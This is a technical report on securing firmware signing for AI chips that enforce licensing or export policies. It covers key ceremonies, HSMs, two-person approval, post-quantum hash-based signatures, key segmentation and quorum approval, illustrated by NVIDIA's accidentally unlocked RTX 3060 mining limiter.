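In 2021 NVIDIA introduced the GeForce RTX 3060, a $329 graphics card for video games. Cryptocurrency miners were buying such cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, so NVIDIA designed the RTX 3060 to slow down when it detected Ethereum mining. This is the closest precedent for a deployment policy on AI chips, because a manufacturer restricted what owners could do with a GPU and some owners had a financial reason to remove the restriction.

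The limiter cut mining speed to about 25 million hashes per second, compared with 45 to 50 million without it, according to Notebookcheck. A miner who removed it would therefore earn 1.8 to 2 times as much cryptocurrency from the same card.

NVIDIA told journalists that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explains that it relied on a secure handshake between the driver on the computer, the chip, and the card's firmware. The handshake was presumably meant to stop miners from bypassing the limit by modifying one of the three.

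Then NVIDIA released a driver that removed the limit. Version 470.05 was a test version for developers, available through Microsoft's Windows Insider programme, that added support for running GPU programs in Windows' built-in Linux system. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that two news sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, tested the driver and found that the card no longer slowed down. According to KitGuru, the two sites confirmed that the driver was enough, although early reports had claimed that owners also needed special firmware for the card. Legit Reviews measured more than 50 million hashes per second.

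NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations (TechRadar, *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*).

#### Why one release was enough

The handshake checked whether the driver was authentic, so it could not block a driver that came from NVIDIA and needed no modification. Any miner could install this driver without technical skill, and every copy worked as well as the original.

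Such a mistake could happen again, because engineers who develop a restriction need a way to turn it off for testing. Code that disables a licence check will therefore probably exist inside any company that builds one. Petrie estimates that a chip maker could produce a first version of his licensing firmware in three months and a more robust one in six. A team working that quickly would have less time to make sure test code stayed out of the public release. One precaution is to sign test versions with a separate development key that chips on sale do not accept.

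#### What NVIDIA could take back

NVIDIA removed the driver from distribution, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that many copies were already available on other sites. NVIDIA could not delete those copies or the ones on miners' computers.

It could still change unsold cards, for example by making them refuse version 470.05. A card already in use would need an update to do the same, and a miner had no reason to install one. Some owners would eventually need a newer driver for a new game, but someone who only mined could keep the old one for years.

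A rollback counter would only partly solve this problem on an AI chip. Suppose version 6 of a chip's firmware removes the licence check by mistake, and version 7 restores it and raises the counter to 7. What happens next depends on what each owner has installed:

- A new chip that leaves the factory with its counter at 7 refuses version 6.
- A chip that has installed version 7 also refuses version 6.
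- A chip running version 5 can still move to version 6, as long as its owner avoids version 7.
- A chip already running version 6 can stay there.

The recall therefore works on new chips and on owners who cooperate. A data centre has more reason than a miner to keep updating, because new AI software often needs new drivers, and the manufacturer could make those drivers incompatible with version 6. This would put pressure on owners to update, but the old firmware would still work with the old driver.

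This one incident shows that a manufacturer can accidentally undo its own restriction, but it is weak evidence of how often that would happen. The mistake was in a driver on the host computer rather than in signed GPU firmware, and NVIDIA may have taken less care over a commercial restriction on a consumer card than it would over a legal duty.

### What carries over to chip firmware

Microsoft and Adobe could limit the damage in ways that may not be available to a chip maker. Antivirus software could block particular files even though their signatures were valid, and Windows could receive updated lists of revoked certificates. A chip at start-up usually has only its stored keys, fuses and rollback counter to check firmware against.

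Attestation also helps less here than against a thief, whose firmware's hash would not be on the manufacturer's approved list. When the manufacturer itself releases a bad image, it will normally add the image's hash to that list, so the chip will pass the check.

| How the bad image gets signed | Example | Would a review of the stored source code find the problem? | Would the image be on the approved list? |
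|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder submits code | Adobe | No, because the code is not stored there | Probably not |
| An intruder alters a release | SolarWinds | No, because the stored code is clean | Yes |
| A reviewer approves harmful code | Netfilter | Possibly, with a more careful review | Yes |
| An employee releases the wrong version | NVIDIA's mining driver | Possibly, if reviewers also check what goes into the release | Yes, until someone notices |
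| An employee secretly signs a modified version | None of these cases | No, if the employee keeps the code elsewhere | Only if the employee can also change the list |

A regulator can't rely on the manufacturer's list to catch the middle three. It would need to test each release itself, or have a way to confirm that the image matches the code it reviewed. The manufacturer's signing records are more useful for catching code that an intruder or employee secretly submitted, because an auditor could look for signatures that don't match any approved release.

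### Insiders

An employee can skip many of the steps that took the SolarWinds intruders months. Petrie's two examples of insider attacks, adding a backdoor and creating a modified version of the firmware, would require different people. A programmer could add a backdoor to a normal release, which would go to every customer, but the backdoor would have to get past reviewers and testers. An employee could send a modified version privately to one buyer without review, but would need access to the signing service or help from someone who had it.

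Petrie and Aarne mention a "single rogue employee" when discussing an enclosure that destroys a secret key if someone tampers with the chip. The chip needs this key to decrypt its firmware and stops working without it. But an attacker with a decrypted copy of the firmware could get every such chip working again, and one employee could leak that copy. That employee would be leaking secret information rather than misusing signing authority. The two risks are similar in scale, because a leaked signed image that removes a restriction could also be used on every chip that accepts it.

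Both papers warn about what an employee could do, but neither passage cites a case in which an employee did it. The incidents above don't provide one either, since Adobe, SolarWinds and Microsoft attributed theirs to outsiders and NVIDIA called its driver a mistake. This record is too limited to estimate how often employees deliberately misuse their authority to sign.

Such cases might stay hidden. Kaspersky and G DATA discovered the ASUS and Netfilter malware because it had reached computers running their products. Firmware that an employee made for one smuggler might run only in that smuggler's data centre, where no security company would see it.

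Intent is also hard to prove. A deliberate backdoor can look like an ordinary programming error, and an engineer who wanted to remove a restriction could leave test code in a release and call it an accident. Nothing suggests that this happened with the mining driver, but outsiders have only NVIDIA's explanation.

Even a company that caught an employee misusing its signing service might prefer to dismiss the person quietly, because a trial would draw attention to weaknesses in the service and could alarm customers. If a foreign intelligence agency had recruited the employee, investigators might also want to keep the case secret.

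The number of people who can get firmware signed on their own therefore matters, even without good data on insiders. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 people have this power and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing it. The chance of at least one misuse over five years is:

> 1 − 0.999^(50 × 5) ≈ 22%

With 10 people it would be about 5%. This assumes that each person's risk is independent, which is probably too optimistic when someone is recruiting insiders. A smuggler or intelligence agency would look for the employee with the largest debts or the strongest grievance, and would need only one. If every release needed approval from two people, the recruiter would have to win over both or deceive one of them.

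## Storing keys and approving each signature

Requiring a second approver helps only if nobody can bypass the approval, for instance by copying the key or changing the list of approvers. A signing procedure therefore has to cover the key from when the manufacturer generates it until the manufacturer destroys it.

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a short paper by staff of NIST and the US National Security Agency (NSA), is the closest thing to an official procedure. Its advice is general because it covers everything from phone apps to firmware. A manufacturer whose firmware enforces a policy should go further than it recommends in several places.

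### Generating the root key in front of witnesses

On most chips, nobody can replace the root key after sale, so a copy made when the key was generated would be useful to a thief for as long as the chips run. Nobody can tell from examining a key whether a copy exists, so the best evidence that none does is the testimony of people who watched the manufacturer generate the key.

Companies therefore generate important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure with witnesses. A typical ceremony goes roughly like this.

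1. Staff bring a new HSM and a computer with no network connection into a closed room. Witnesses check the serial numbers and seals.
2. The HSM generates the key pair from its own source of random numbers. If those numbers were predictable, someone could work out the key without ever touching the HSM.
3. Staff copy out the public key, and each witness writes down its hash.
4. Staff put encrypted backups on other HSMs and divide the smart cards needed to restore them among several people.
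5. Everyone signs the record, and staff seal the equipment and lock it away.

Years later, anyone can still compare the witnesses' copies of the hash with the hash in the fuses of a chip on sale. This check would have caught the test keys that PC makers left in their products.

### Keeping the root key offline

After the ceremony, the root key should stay disconnected from any network and sign only certificates for lower keys, which then sign the firmware. A manufacturer might release firmware every week but need a new lower key only once a year, so it can keep the root key in a safe, where someone who breaks into the company's network cannot reach it. If a thief gets a lower key, the manufacturer can use the root key to authorise a replacement.

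Cooper and colleagues advise against making a device's most trusted public key permanent, because if the matching private key were stolen, the device would be vulnerable with no remedy. Most of the Arm, Intel and AMD designs make this root key permanent anyway, with good reason, since an owner who could change it could install their own. The manufacturer therefore has to store the private key especially carefully.

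Some chips do not allow this arrangement. In Caliptra, the keys on the manufacturer's list sign the firmware header directly, so at least one of them must be available for every release. The manufacturer can still keep the unused keys offline as spares.

### What an HSM prevents

Because the private key never leaves the HSM, an intruder who takes over the connected computer can get signatures only while the access lasts, whereas someone who copies a key from an ordinary file can go on signing for years.

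An HSM does not stop someone with permission to sign from signing a harmful image, as happened at Adobe. With SHA-384, the HSM receives only a 48-byte hash, however large the firmware image is, and the hash does not show whether the image still contains a licence check.

Buyers usually compare HSMs by their level under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. In outline, the physical and login requirements are:

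- Level 1 requires ordinary commercial-quality components, with no special physical protection.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and requires operators to log in by role.
- Level 3 requires the device to erase its keys if someone opens it, and to identify each operator individually.
- Level 4 adds protection against penetration from any direction and against abnormal voltage or temperature.

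A laboratory tests the device against these requirements, and the certificate covers only the device. Even a Level 4 HSM would have failed as Adobe's did if it had accepted requests from a badly protected build server.

Companies that sign software with publicly trusted certificates have had to keep their keys in certified hardware since 1 June 2023, according to DigiCert's *What are code signing best practices*. The rule does not cover a chip maker's own root key, which does not depend on a public certificate, so a GPU maker may face a weaker formal requirement than the developer of a small Windows utility. DigiCert, which sells certificates, recommends the same protection for such keys.

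### Approving a release

Cooper and colleagues describe a developer, who writes, builds and submits the code, and a signer, who manages the keys. When a policy depends on the firmware, the manufacturer should divide the work further, so that different people write the code, build it, approve it and operate the HSM. Otherwise, a programmer could approve their own backdoor, or a build engineer who also ran the HSM could sign code that nobody had reviewed.

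A release would then go through these steps.

1. Programmers finish the source code, and reviewers from outside their team check it.
2. Two teams build the image on separate systems and compare the digests. This catches an intruder who alters only one build, as in the SolarWinds attack. It requires a build process that produces identical bytes each time, which can take some work to set up.
3. One person submits the image to the signing service, with its version number, the products it is for and the reason for the release.
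4. At least two approvers compare the digest in the request with the digest from the builds, and confirm that someone has tested that image on a production chip. Each approves the digest using a personal hardware token.
5. The signing service checks the approvals and passes the digest to the HSM.
6. Before the image leaves the company, a machine with no access to the private key checks the signature, digest and version number.

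The approvers need to approve a digest rather than a file name or version number, because someone could replace the file after they looked at it. They also need to read the digest on a trustworthy screen. If both use the same infected computer, an intruder could show them the right digest and send the HSM a different one.

#### Requiring two people

NIST's advice on this is weaker than a policy needs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that companies "consider" having two people approve code, using multi-factor authentication, or both. Multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a hardware token, makes it harder for an outsider to impersonate an employee, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee who already has both.

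An administrator who can add approvers without a second person's consent can also bypass a two-person rule by creating two accounts and approving a release with both. Cooper and colleagues recommend separating the administrator of the signing system from the people who submit code, but changes to the list of approvers should also require two people.

A rule requiring two approvals is hardest to follow when a security fix is urgent. If only two people can approve releases and one is on holiday, staff will want to bypass the rule. Naming five approvers and requiring any two of them avoids this. The approvers still work for one company, so the rule offers little protection against an order from its management. A quorum of separate organisations would offer more.

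DigiCert advises companies to sign code in their automated build systems rather than on employees' computers, which prevents improvised signing that nobody records. But a build system that can get a signature without human approval has the same permission that intruders exploited at Adobe. A manufacturer can get most of the benefit of automation by letting the build system request signatures and having people approve each request.

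#### Keeping development keys apart

Developers often sign test builds, some with restrictions switched off, so many people and machines need access to a development key. Cooper and colleagues recommend a separate signing system for development, with keys that do not lead back to the production root key. Chips sold to customers will then reject every test build, including any that a company releases by mistake, as NVIDIA did with its mining driver.

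The paper allows the separation to be "physical or logical", and logical separation can mean different accounts on the same equipment. Separate equipment is safer here because one wrong setting could otherwise send a test build to the production HSM.

#### Recording every request

The signing service should record the digest, submitter, approvers and time of every request, including those it refuses. Cooper and colleagues advise companies to review these records for unusual activity and to protect them so that someone who breaches the signing system cannot overwrite past entries. One way to protect them is to copy each entry immediately to a machine that a different team controls.

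The records are most useful when someone compares them with the HSM's own count of signatures. If the HSM has made 214 signatures in a year and the records contain 212 approved requests, two signatures are unexplained. Until they are explained, the company should assume that there may be two signed images it has never seen.

#### Rotating the keys

Replacing the lower keys regularly limits how many releases depend on each one and gives staff practice at replacing keys, which they will need to do after a theft. But a chip does not check the date at start-up, so it will accept a retired key until the manufacturer revokes the key or raises the relevant rollback counter. After five annual replacements, a chip may accept six keys instead of one.

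The manufacturer can reduce this risk by destroying each old private key, along with its backups, in front of witnesses. The old releases will still run, but nobody can sign new ones with that key unless an undiscovered copy exists. Rotating the root key usually helps only chips that the manufacturer has not made yet.

### The state of NIST's guidance

The code-signing paper dates from January 2018. NIST's guidance on keys in general is *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57 Part 1). According to NIST, Revision 5, from 2020, emphasises protecting the metadata attached to each key and discusses access control and key inventories. Barker and Barker (2025) drafted Revision 6, which adds the new quantum-resistant algorithms, and NIST took comments on the draft until February 2026.

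A third document, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, or SP 800-193, deals with the device that receives the firmware. Regenscheid (2018) wrote it for computer makers, component suppliers, and the people who buy and manage their products. It covers protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from them.

Microchip's *Public Keys* quotes a rule from SP 800-193 that only an authenticated update or a "secure local update mechanism" may change the public keys a device trusts. A local update normally requires someone to be at the machine. That is sensible when an administrator is repairing a server, but the owner of an AI chip can be at the machine too. A device could follow SP 800-193 and still let its owner replace the keys that protect a policy.

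All three documents are voluntary for private companies, so a regulator that wants a chip maker to follow them would have to make compliance a condition of, for example, an export licence.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Most chips check firmware with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could work out the private key from the public key. The public key comes with the firmware, so anyone with such a computer could sign anything, and neither an HSM nor a two-person rule would stop them.

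The RSA check on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs would be vulnerable to a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. Longer RSA keys would not help, according to *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (NSA, 2024). Only small quantum computers exist so far. NSA writes that it does not know when one capable of breaking these signatures will exist, and that experts disagree about the timing.

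Firmware is one of the first things NSA wants to change because the code that checks signatures is often fixed for the life of a system. Its list of approved algorithms, called CNSA 2.0, comes with these deadlines for US national security systems:

- From 1 January 2027, new purchases must comply.
- By 31 December 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support the new algorithms.
- By 31 December 2031, use of the new algorithms is mandatory.

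Each deadline allows for exceptions. Stern (2026) repeated the 2030 and 2031 dates in NSA slides in March 2026. According to Keyfactor's *Post-Quantum Readiness for IT & Software*, NSA expects suppliers to prefer the new algorithms for firmware signing now and to use only those by 2030.

NSA says it is not setting requirements for anyone outside national security systems, so these dates do not bind a GPU made for a commercial cloud. NIST's timetable for civilian agencies is slower. According to Keyfactor, a security software vendor, the timetable discourages new use of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures from 2030 and disallows them from 2035. A chip made in 2027 could still be running then, and if its ROM can check only RSA signatures, a firmware update cannot add support for another kind.

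#### ML-DSA, LMS and XMSS

NSA accepts three schemes for signing firmware. It accepts ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in August 2024, for signatures of every kind, but requires the largest version, ML-DSA-87. It accepts the other two, LMS and XMSS, only for software and firmware. These two rely entirely on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for longer than the mathematics behind ML-DSA.

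LMS and XMSS are awkward to use because the signer must keep track of every signature it has made, which ML-DSA does not require. In December 2024, NSA still preferred that manufacturers start with LMS or XMSS, because certified products were already available and chips take years to design. It considers ML-DSA reasonable for companies that need more signatures than one LMS or XMSS key can provide, or that sign at several sites.

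### Why a one-time key must sign only once

An LMS key consists of many one-time keys, each of which may sign only one message. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020), which sets out NIST's rules for LMS and XMSS, explains how a one-time key works.

The signer writes the image's digest as a series of digits, each from 0 to 15, for example, and has a secret number for each position. Hashing the secret number 15 times in a row gives the public value for that position. To sign a 6, the signer hashes the secret number six times and publishes the result. The chip hashes that result nine more times and checks that the output matches the public value.

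Anyone could hash the published result once more and turn the 6 into a 7. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum that goes down whenever a digit of the digest goes up. A forger who changed the 6 to a 7 would have to sign a smaller checksum, which would require running the hash function backwards, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

Suppose the signer uses the same one-time key on a second image, whose digest has a 3 in that position. A forger can start from the 3 and reach any digit from 3 to 15. In each checksum position, the forger can likewise start from the lower of the two published digits. The forger can then search for a harmful image whose digest and checksum contain only digits the forger can reach. Cooper, Apon and colleagues warn that such forgeries become computationally feasible after a single reuse.

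LMS combines the one-time keys by hashing their public halves in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. That last hash is the long-term public key, and the structure is called a tree. A tree with 20 levels of pairing has a height of 20:

> 2^20 = 1,048,576 one-time keys, and so 1,048,576 signatures

At 100 signatures a day, the tree would last almost 29 years. If developers also used it for test builds and made 1,000 signatures a day, it would run out in less than three years, and the manufacturer could sign no more updates with it. The smallest tree NIST allows has a height of 5 and makes 32 signatures. That could be enough for a root key that only authorises lower keys, though anyone who got access to that key could use up all 32 in minutes.

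The HSM numbers the one-time keys and uses them in order. NIST requires the HSM to save the next number in permanent memory before it releases a signature. If it released the signature first and lost power before saving the number, it could use the same key again after restarting.

The numbering also helps an auditor, because each signature includes its number. If the published releases have the numbers 0 to 211 except for 187, someone should find out what, if anything, was signed with number 187. The gap may be harmless, since Cooper, Apon and colleagues note that an HSM can occasionally skip a number. Two different images with the same number would be much more serious, because this would mean either that the HSM is faulty or that there is a second copy of the key.

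### Two HSMs and one LMS key

A manufacturer needs a second HSM in case the first one breaks. With RSA or ML-DSA it can copy the key. With LMS, two HSMs with the same key would both start at number 0, and the second signature would already be a reuse. Giving each HSM its own half of a height-20 tree would avoid this:

> HSM A: numbers 0 to 524,287
> HSM B: numbers 524,288 to 1,048,575

The ranges do not overlap, and each HSM can make 524,288 signatures. But this arrangement requires exporting half of the private key material from the HSM that generated it, which NIST's 2020 rules prohibit even if the material is encrypted. The same rules therefore prohibit making an encrypted backup of an LMS key, as an ordinary key ceremony would.

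Cooper, Apon and colleagues offer two alternatives. The manufacturer can generate a separate tree in each HSM and design the chip to accept either public key. Or it can use two layers of trees, in which a top tree signs the public keys of lower trees in different HSMs, and the lower trees sign the firmware. The chip then needs only one public key.

In one example, a company expects to need at most 10,000 signatures. It creates ten lower trees in each of two HSMs, with 1,024 one-time keys per tree. Each HSM can therefore make 10,240 signatures, which is enough even if the other fails. The company should create all 20 lower trees at the first ceremony, because it can't add more if the HSM with the top tree breaks.

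NSA does not allow the two-layer versions in national security systems. A chip maker that supplies those systems must use either two separate trees or ML-DSA. With separate trees, the chip has to recognise both public keys from the start, so the chip maker must decide how many HSMs it will need before it makes the chip.

The ban on exporting keys may not last. Moody (2024) announced in *Update on SP 800-208* that, after complaints from industry, NIST would revise its rules to allow export with safeguards. The revision was still in progress in April 2025, according to NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS*. Backups would then be possible but dangerous. Suppose a manufacturer makes a backup when the next number is 5,000. The HSM signs 40 more images, using numbers 5,000 to 5,039, and then breaks. A replacement restored from the backup would start at 5,000 and reuse a key with its first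 signature.

The manufacturer could avoid this by starting the replacement at a number that the old HSM cannot have reached, such as 524,288. That wastes half a million signatures, which matters little if the manufacturer uses 100 a day. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, September 2026) gives guidance on managing such backups.

NSA's preferred version of LMS has another drawback for policies because it shortens each hash to 192 bits to save space. Cooper, Apon and colleagues note that a signer with enormous computing power might be able to prepare two images that share one signature. A manufacturer could then show a regulator one image and release the other. This is very unlikely because it would take about 2^96 hashes, but a regulator worried about it can ask for the 256-bit version, which NSA also approves.

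### What an auditor should ask for

Written procedures show what a company intends to do, so an auditor should also ask for records that are hard to fabricate later and test some of the controls in person.

| Step | Evidence to ask for | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Root key ceremony | The script, video, signed record and HSM serial numbers; the fuse hash of a chip bought on the open market | The hash differs from the witnesses' copies, or a backup HSM is missing |
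| Offline root key | A log of each time staff opened the safe, and what they signed | A certificate from the root key with no matching entry |
| HSM storage | The FIPS certificate for that exact model and firmware | A private key in a file, a code repository or a build machine |
| Separate development keys | A demonstration that a chip on sale rejects a test build | The chip runs it |
| Separate roles | The signing system's current permissions, compared with the staff list | One person can submit and approve, or a former employee still has access |
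| Two approvers | A live attempt to sign with one approval, and to add an approver with one administrator | Either attempt works |
| Records | The HSM's signature count or LMS numbers, compared with approved requests | A signature without a request |
| Independent check | A sample release, which the auditor builds from the reviewed code | The digests differ and nobody can explain why |
| Rotation | Witnessed records of destroyed keys, and a list of keys that chips still accept | A new release with a retired key's signature |

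The auditor should choose the sample releases, because a company that knew which ones to expect could prepare them carefully.

### What chip makers publish

Intel says it keeps its production keys in HSMs. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, and the statement does not establish how many people must approve a signature.

Other published material mostly covers how the chip checks firmware. CHIPS Alliance specifies how Caliptra verifies firmware, Arm's boot-security guide has a section on creating certificates and managing keys, and Microchip tells customers how to lock the memory that holds their public keys. Customers need this information to build products, and outsiders can use it to look for design mistakes, but it does not reveal how a manufacturer guards its own private key.

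The *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* for OpenTitan, an open chip design, specifies a combination of elliptic-curve signatures and SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that does not require the signer to keep count of signatures. A buyer can see from this that the design has some protection against quantum computers but would not satisfy NSA, which has not approved SLH-DSA for any use in national security systems. To get equally specific answers about a manufacturer's ceremonies, approvers and signature counts, a regulator would probably need a legal or contractual right to inspect them.

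## Dividing signing authority between keys and between parties

Every chip that accepts a signing key depends on that key's security, however carefully the manufacturer guards it. Segmentation gives different chips different keys, so someone who steals one key can sign firmware for only part of the fleet. Joint approval makes each chip require signatures from several keys, so one stolen key is not enough to sign firmware for any chip.

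### Choosing which chips share a key

The simplest way to segment signing keys is to use a different one for each chip model. This takes little extra work, because the manufacturer already programs fuses at the factory and each model usually needs its own firmware. It gives little protection, though, if one model makes up most of the chips in use.

Segmenting keys by region suits export controls. The fuses do not change when a chip moves, so a smuggled chip still needs firmware signed with the key for its original region. But the manufacturer has to choose the region when it programs the fuses, which makes it harder to sell leftover stock elsewhere. A smuggler who has one region's key will also look for chips from that region, so the region's share of sales may understate the damage from a compromised key.

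Segmenting by customer creates the smallest groups. If a cloud company with 20,000 GPUs has its own key, a leak of that key exposes only those GPUs. But with 200 customers and a weekly release, the manufacturer would make 10,400 signatures a year instead of 52. It would also have to keep track of resold chips, which would still need firmware signed with the first customer's key.

The manufacturer can also use different keys for different functions on the same chip. For example, one team could hold the key for ordinary firmware and a regulator could hold the key for the licence check. An engineer who fixed a memory fault would then be unable to sign a new licence check.

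A separate policy key works only if the ordinary firmware cannot skip or switch off the policy code. If the ordinary firmware loads the policy code and checks its signature, someone with the ordinary key can sign a version that leaves out that step. The policy code should therefore start first and have a hash of its own key stored in the fuses. The hardware should prevent later code from changing the policy code or overriding its command to halt the chip.

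Dividing keys by function can also prevent finished products from accepting test keys. In OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, each key has a type that determines when the chip will accept it. Test keys work only on chips in an unlocked test state or in the state for returned chips. Chips in the production state reject them, so the protection does not depend on people heeding a "DO NOT TRUST" label.

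#### When separate keys give no separation

A shared root key can cancel the benefit of segmentation. Suppose five products each have their own firmware key, but one root key signs the certificates for all five. Someone who steals the root key can authorise a new firmware key for every product, whereas a stolen firmware key exposes only one. To separate the products fully, the manufacturer needs a different root key for each product and has to put that key's hash in the product's fuses.

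Storing keys together has much the same effect. The four Lenovo product lines in the 2022 leak each had its own pair of Boot Guard keys, but one breach exposed all eight. Likewise, an intruder who can submit requests to a signing service can use every key the service controls.

An earlier Caliptra fuse layout from CHIPS Alliance stores one hash covering four elliptic-curve keys and 32 LMS keys, with fuses for revoking them. The extra keys let the manufacturer replace a stolen one, but they do not segment signing authority, because a thief could use any of them until the manufacturer revokes it. The spares therefore need to stay offline.

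### The chance of losing control

To compare these arrangements, assume that each key has a 1% chance of loss per year, that losses are independent, and that nobody notices or replaces a lost key for five years. These assumptions are illustrative because nobody has published reliable loss rates for firmware keys.

> One key: 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%
>
> At least one of five keys: 1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22%
>
> At least three of five keys, with p = 4.9%: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.11%

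| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can sign for some chips | Chance that thieves can sign for every chip | Expected share of the fleet exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for every chip | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Five keys, and every chip accepts any of them | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Five keys, each for a fifth of the fleet | 22% | 0.00003% | 4.9% |
| Five keys, and every chip needs signatures from three | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

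Segmentation leaves the expected exposure unchanged. It makes a small loss more likely and a total loss extremely unlikely, which helps if the policy can tolerate some failures. A licensing scheme that loses control of a fifth of its chips still restricts the other four-fifths. But a fifth of a million-chip fleet is 200,000 chips, which could be far too many if the policy is meant to prevent anyone from assembling a large unlicensed cluster.

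Requiring three of five signatures reduces every figure to 0.11%, but only if the five parties are likely to fail separately. Suppose there is also a 1% chance over the five years of one event that compromises at least three keys at once:

> 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0011) ≈ 1.1%

The risk is now ten times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared event. Requiring all five signatures would still leave a risk of about 1% if the event compromised every key. The event could be a flaw in an HSM model that all the parties bought, a break-in at a contractor that serves them all, or an order from a government with authority over three of them. Past a certain point, the parties reduce the risk more by using different equipment and staff than by adding signers.

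The signers can also all make the same mistake. If the manufacturer builds the image and sends the signers its digest, five honest parties may sign the same sabotaged release. Each signer has to build the image from code it has reviewed, or at least rely on a build that the manufacturer does not control.

Replacing keys regularly is more useful with joint approval than with a single key. The 0.11% risk is based on a thief having five years to collect three keys. If the parties replaced all five keys every year, and the chips refused the old ones, the thief would have to get three in the same year, and the five-year risk would fall to about 0.005%. With a single key, yearly replacement would limit how long a stolen key was useful, but the chance of at least one theft over five years would still be 4.9%.

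### How a chip counts approvals

The most detailed proposal for joint approval on AI chips is part of a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The design seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors the chip's data and can disable the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says the power to set the chip's rules could belong to anyone "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states".

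The guarantee processor runs firmware too, so someone has to authorise its updates. Petrie and Aarne propose quorum approval, in which at least k of n named parties must sign an update, and provide pseudocode for it.

1. Compute the hash of the new firmware.
2. Take the first signature and look up the signer in a list of authorised parties. Ignore the signature if the signer is not on the list.
3. Ignore the signature if this signer already counts towards the total.
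4. Check the signature with the signer's public key. If it is valid, add the signer to the total.
5. Accept the firmware as soon as the total reaches k. If the signatures run out first, refuse it.

Suppose the authorised parties are A, B, C, D and E, and at least three of them must sign an update (k = 3). An update arrives with two valid signatures from A, one from B and one from an unknown party, F. The chip counts A and B once each, ignores F, and refuses the update.

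The third step prevents one party from signing three times, but it counts names rather than keys. If the list contained the same public key under two names, the key's owner would count twice, so whoever sets up the list has to confirm that the keys are all different. The chip still needs a rollback counter.

#### Changing the rules for later updates

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the number of signatures required could depend on the update. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might take a smaller majority. An update could also change who may approve later updates, which would let the group replace a member or a stolen key.

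If an ordinary update can change the list of signers or the number of signatures required, three parties under a three-of-five rule could remove the other two and lower the requirement to one signature. Such changes should therefore require more signatures than an ordinary update. Requiring all five would protect every member from being removed without its consent, but a single member could then block the others from replacing its stolen key.

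A quorum cannot enforce a new rule on owners who decline the update, so the owner's consent is effectively one more required approval. Petrie and Aarne propose that each usage licence specify a minimum firmware version. A chip with an older version would stop working until its owner updated it. The owner could deliver the licence and the update by any channel, so the chip would not need an internet connection. With three-month licences, though, an owner could delay a new rule for up to three months.

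### Separate signatures and threshold signatures

Petrie and Aarne's check uses a separate signature from each party, so the chip and anyone who later has a copy of the image can identify who approved it. If a malicious release turns up with valid signatures from A, B and D, investigators know which three keys to examine.

Requiring several signatures adds data and complicates the start-up code. With ML-DSA-87, a public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature takes 4,627, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*. Five public keys and three signatures would therefore take 26,841 bytes, which is small compared with a typical firmware image. However, if a chip's ROM checks only one key, that stage of start-up cannot be changed to require several signatures after the chip leaves the factory.

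In a threshold signature scheme, each party holds a share of one private key, and any k parties can use their shares to produce a single signature. An AI chip can check it with one public key, as it would any other signature.

*Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (2026) describes a way to divide signing authority between parties with LMS and XMSS, based on work by Kelsey and colleagues. A trusted dealer splits the secret values behind each one-time key into shares, distributes the shares and deletes the originals. The parties can reproduce an original value only by combining its shares with XOR, an operation on individual bits. For example, the shares 0110 and 1101 combine to give 1011, but neither share alone reveals anything about that result. Under a three-of-five rule, a coordinator picks three signers for each image, and all three take part.

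The dealer is a single point of failure during setup, because anyone who kept the original values could sign alone. The parties would need to watch the dealer's work as closely as they would a key ceremony. Distributing shares also appears to conflict with NIST's 2020 ban on exporting LMS key material.

The signers must never use a one-time key twice, even in different groups of three. Any two groups of three from five parties share at least one member, who can notice the reuse if they are honest and keep good records. If only two of the five had to sign, two groups might share no member. When k of n parties must sign, an overlap is certain only if k is more than half of n.

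A threshold signature does not show the chip which parties signed, so investigators have to rely on the parties' own records. The public key on the chip also stays the same when a member leaves, and former members who together hold enough old shares could still sign.

Compatibility also depends on the signature scheme. The method for LMS and XMSS would not produce the SLH-DSA half of OpenTitan's double signature, so the signers would need another method for that half.

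A threshold scheme is also weaker for chips already on sale, because the manufacturer has held the complete private key since before they left the factory. It could split the key now and destroy the original, but nobody could prove that no other copy existed. The scheme offers more assurance on a new chip if the signers take part from the start.

### Who can block an urgent repair

Each extra required signature makes a malicious release harder to approve, but a security fix needs the same signatures. When k of n parties must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block an update by refusing. For example, if three of five must sign, any three can block it.

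The next table uses the earlier assumptions about key loss, without a shared cause. Again for illustration, it also gives each party a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign on the day of an emergency.

| Signatures required from five parties | Chance of losing control in five years | Parties needed to block a release | Chance that a repair is blocked that day |
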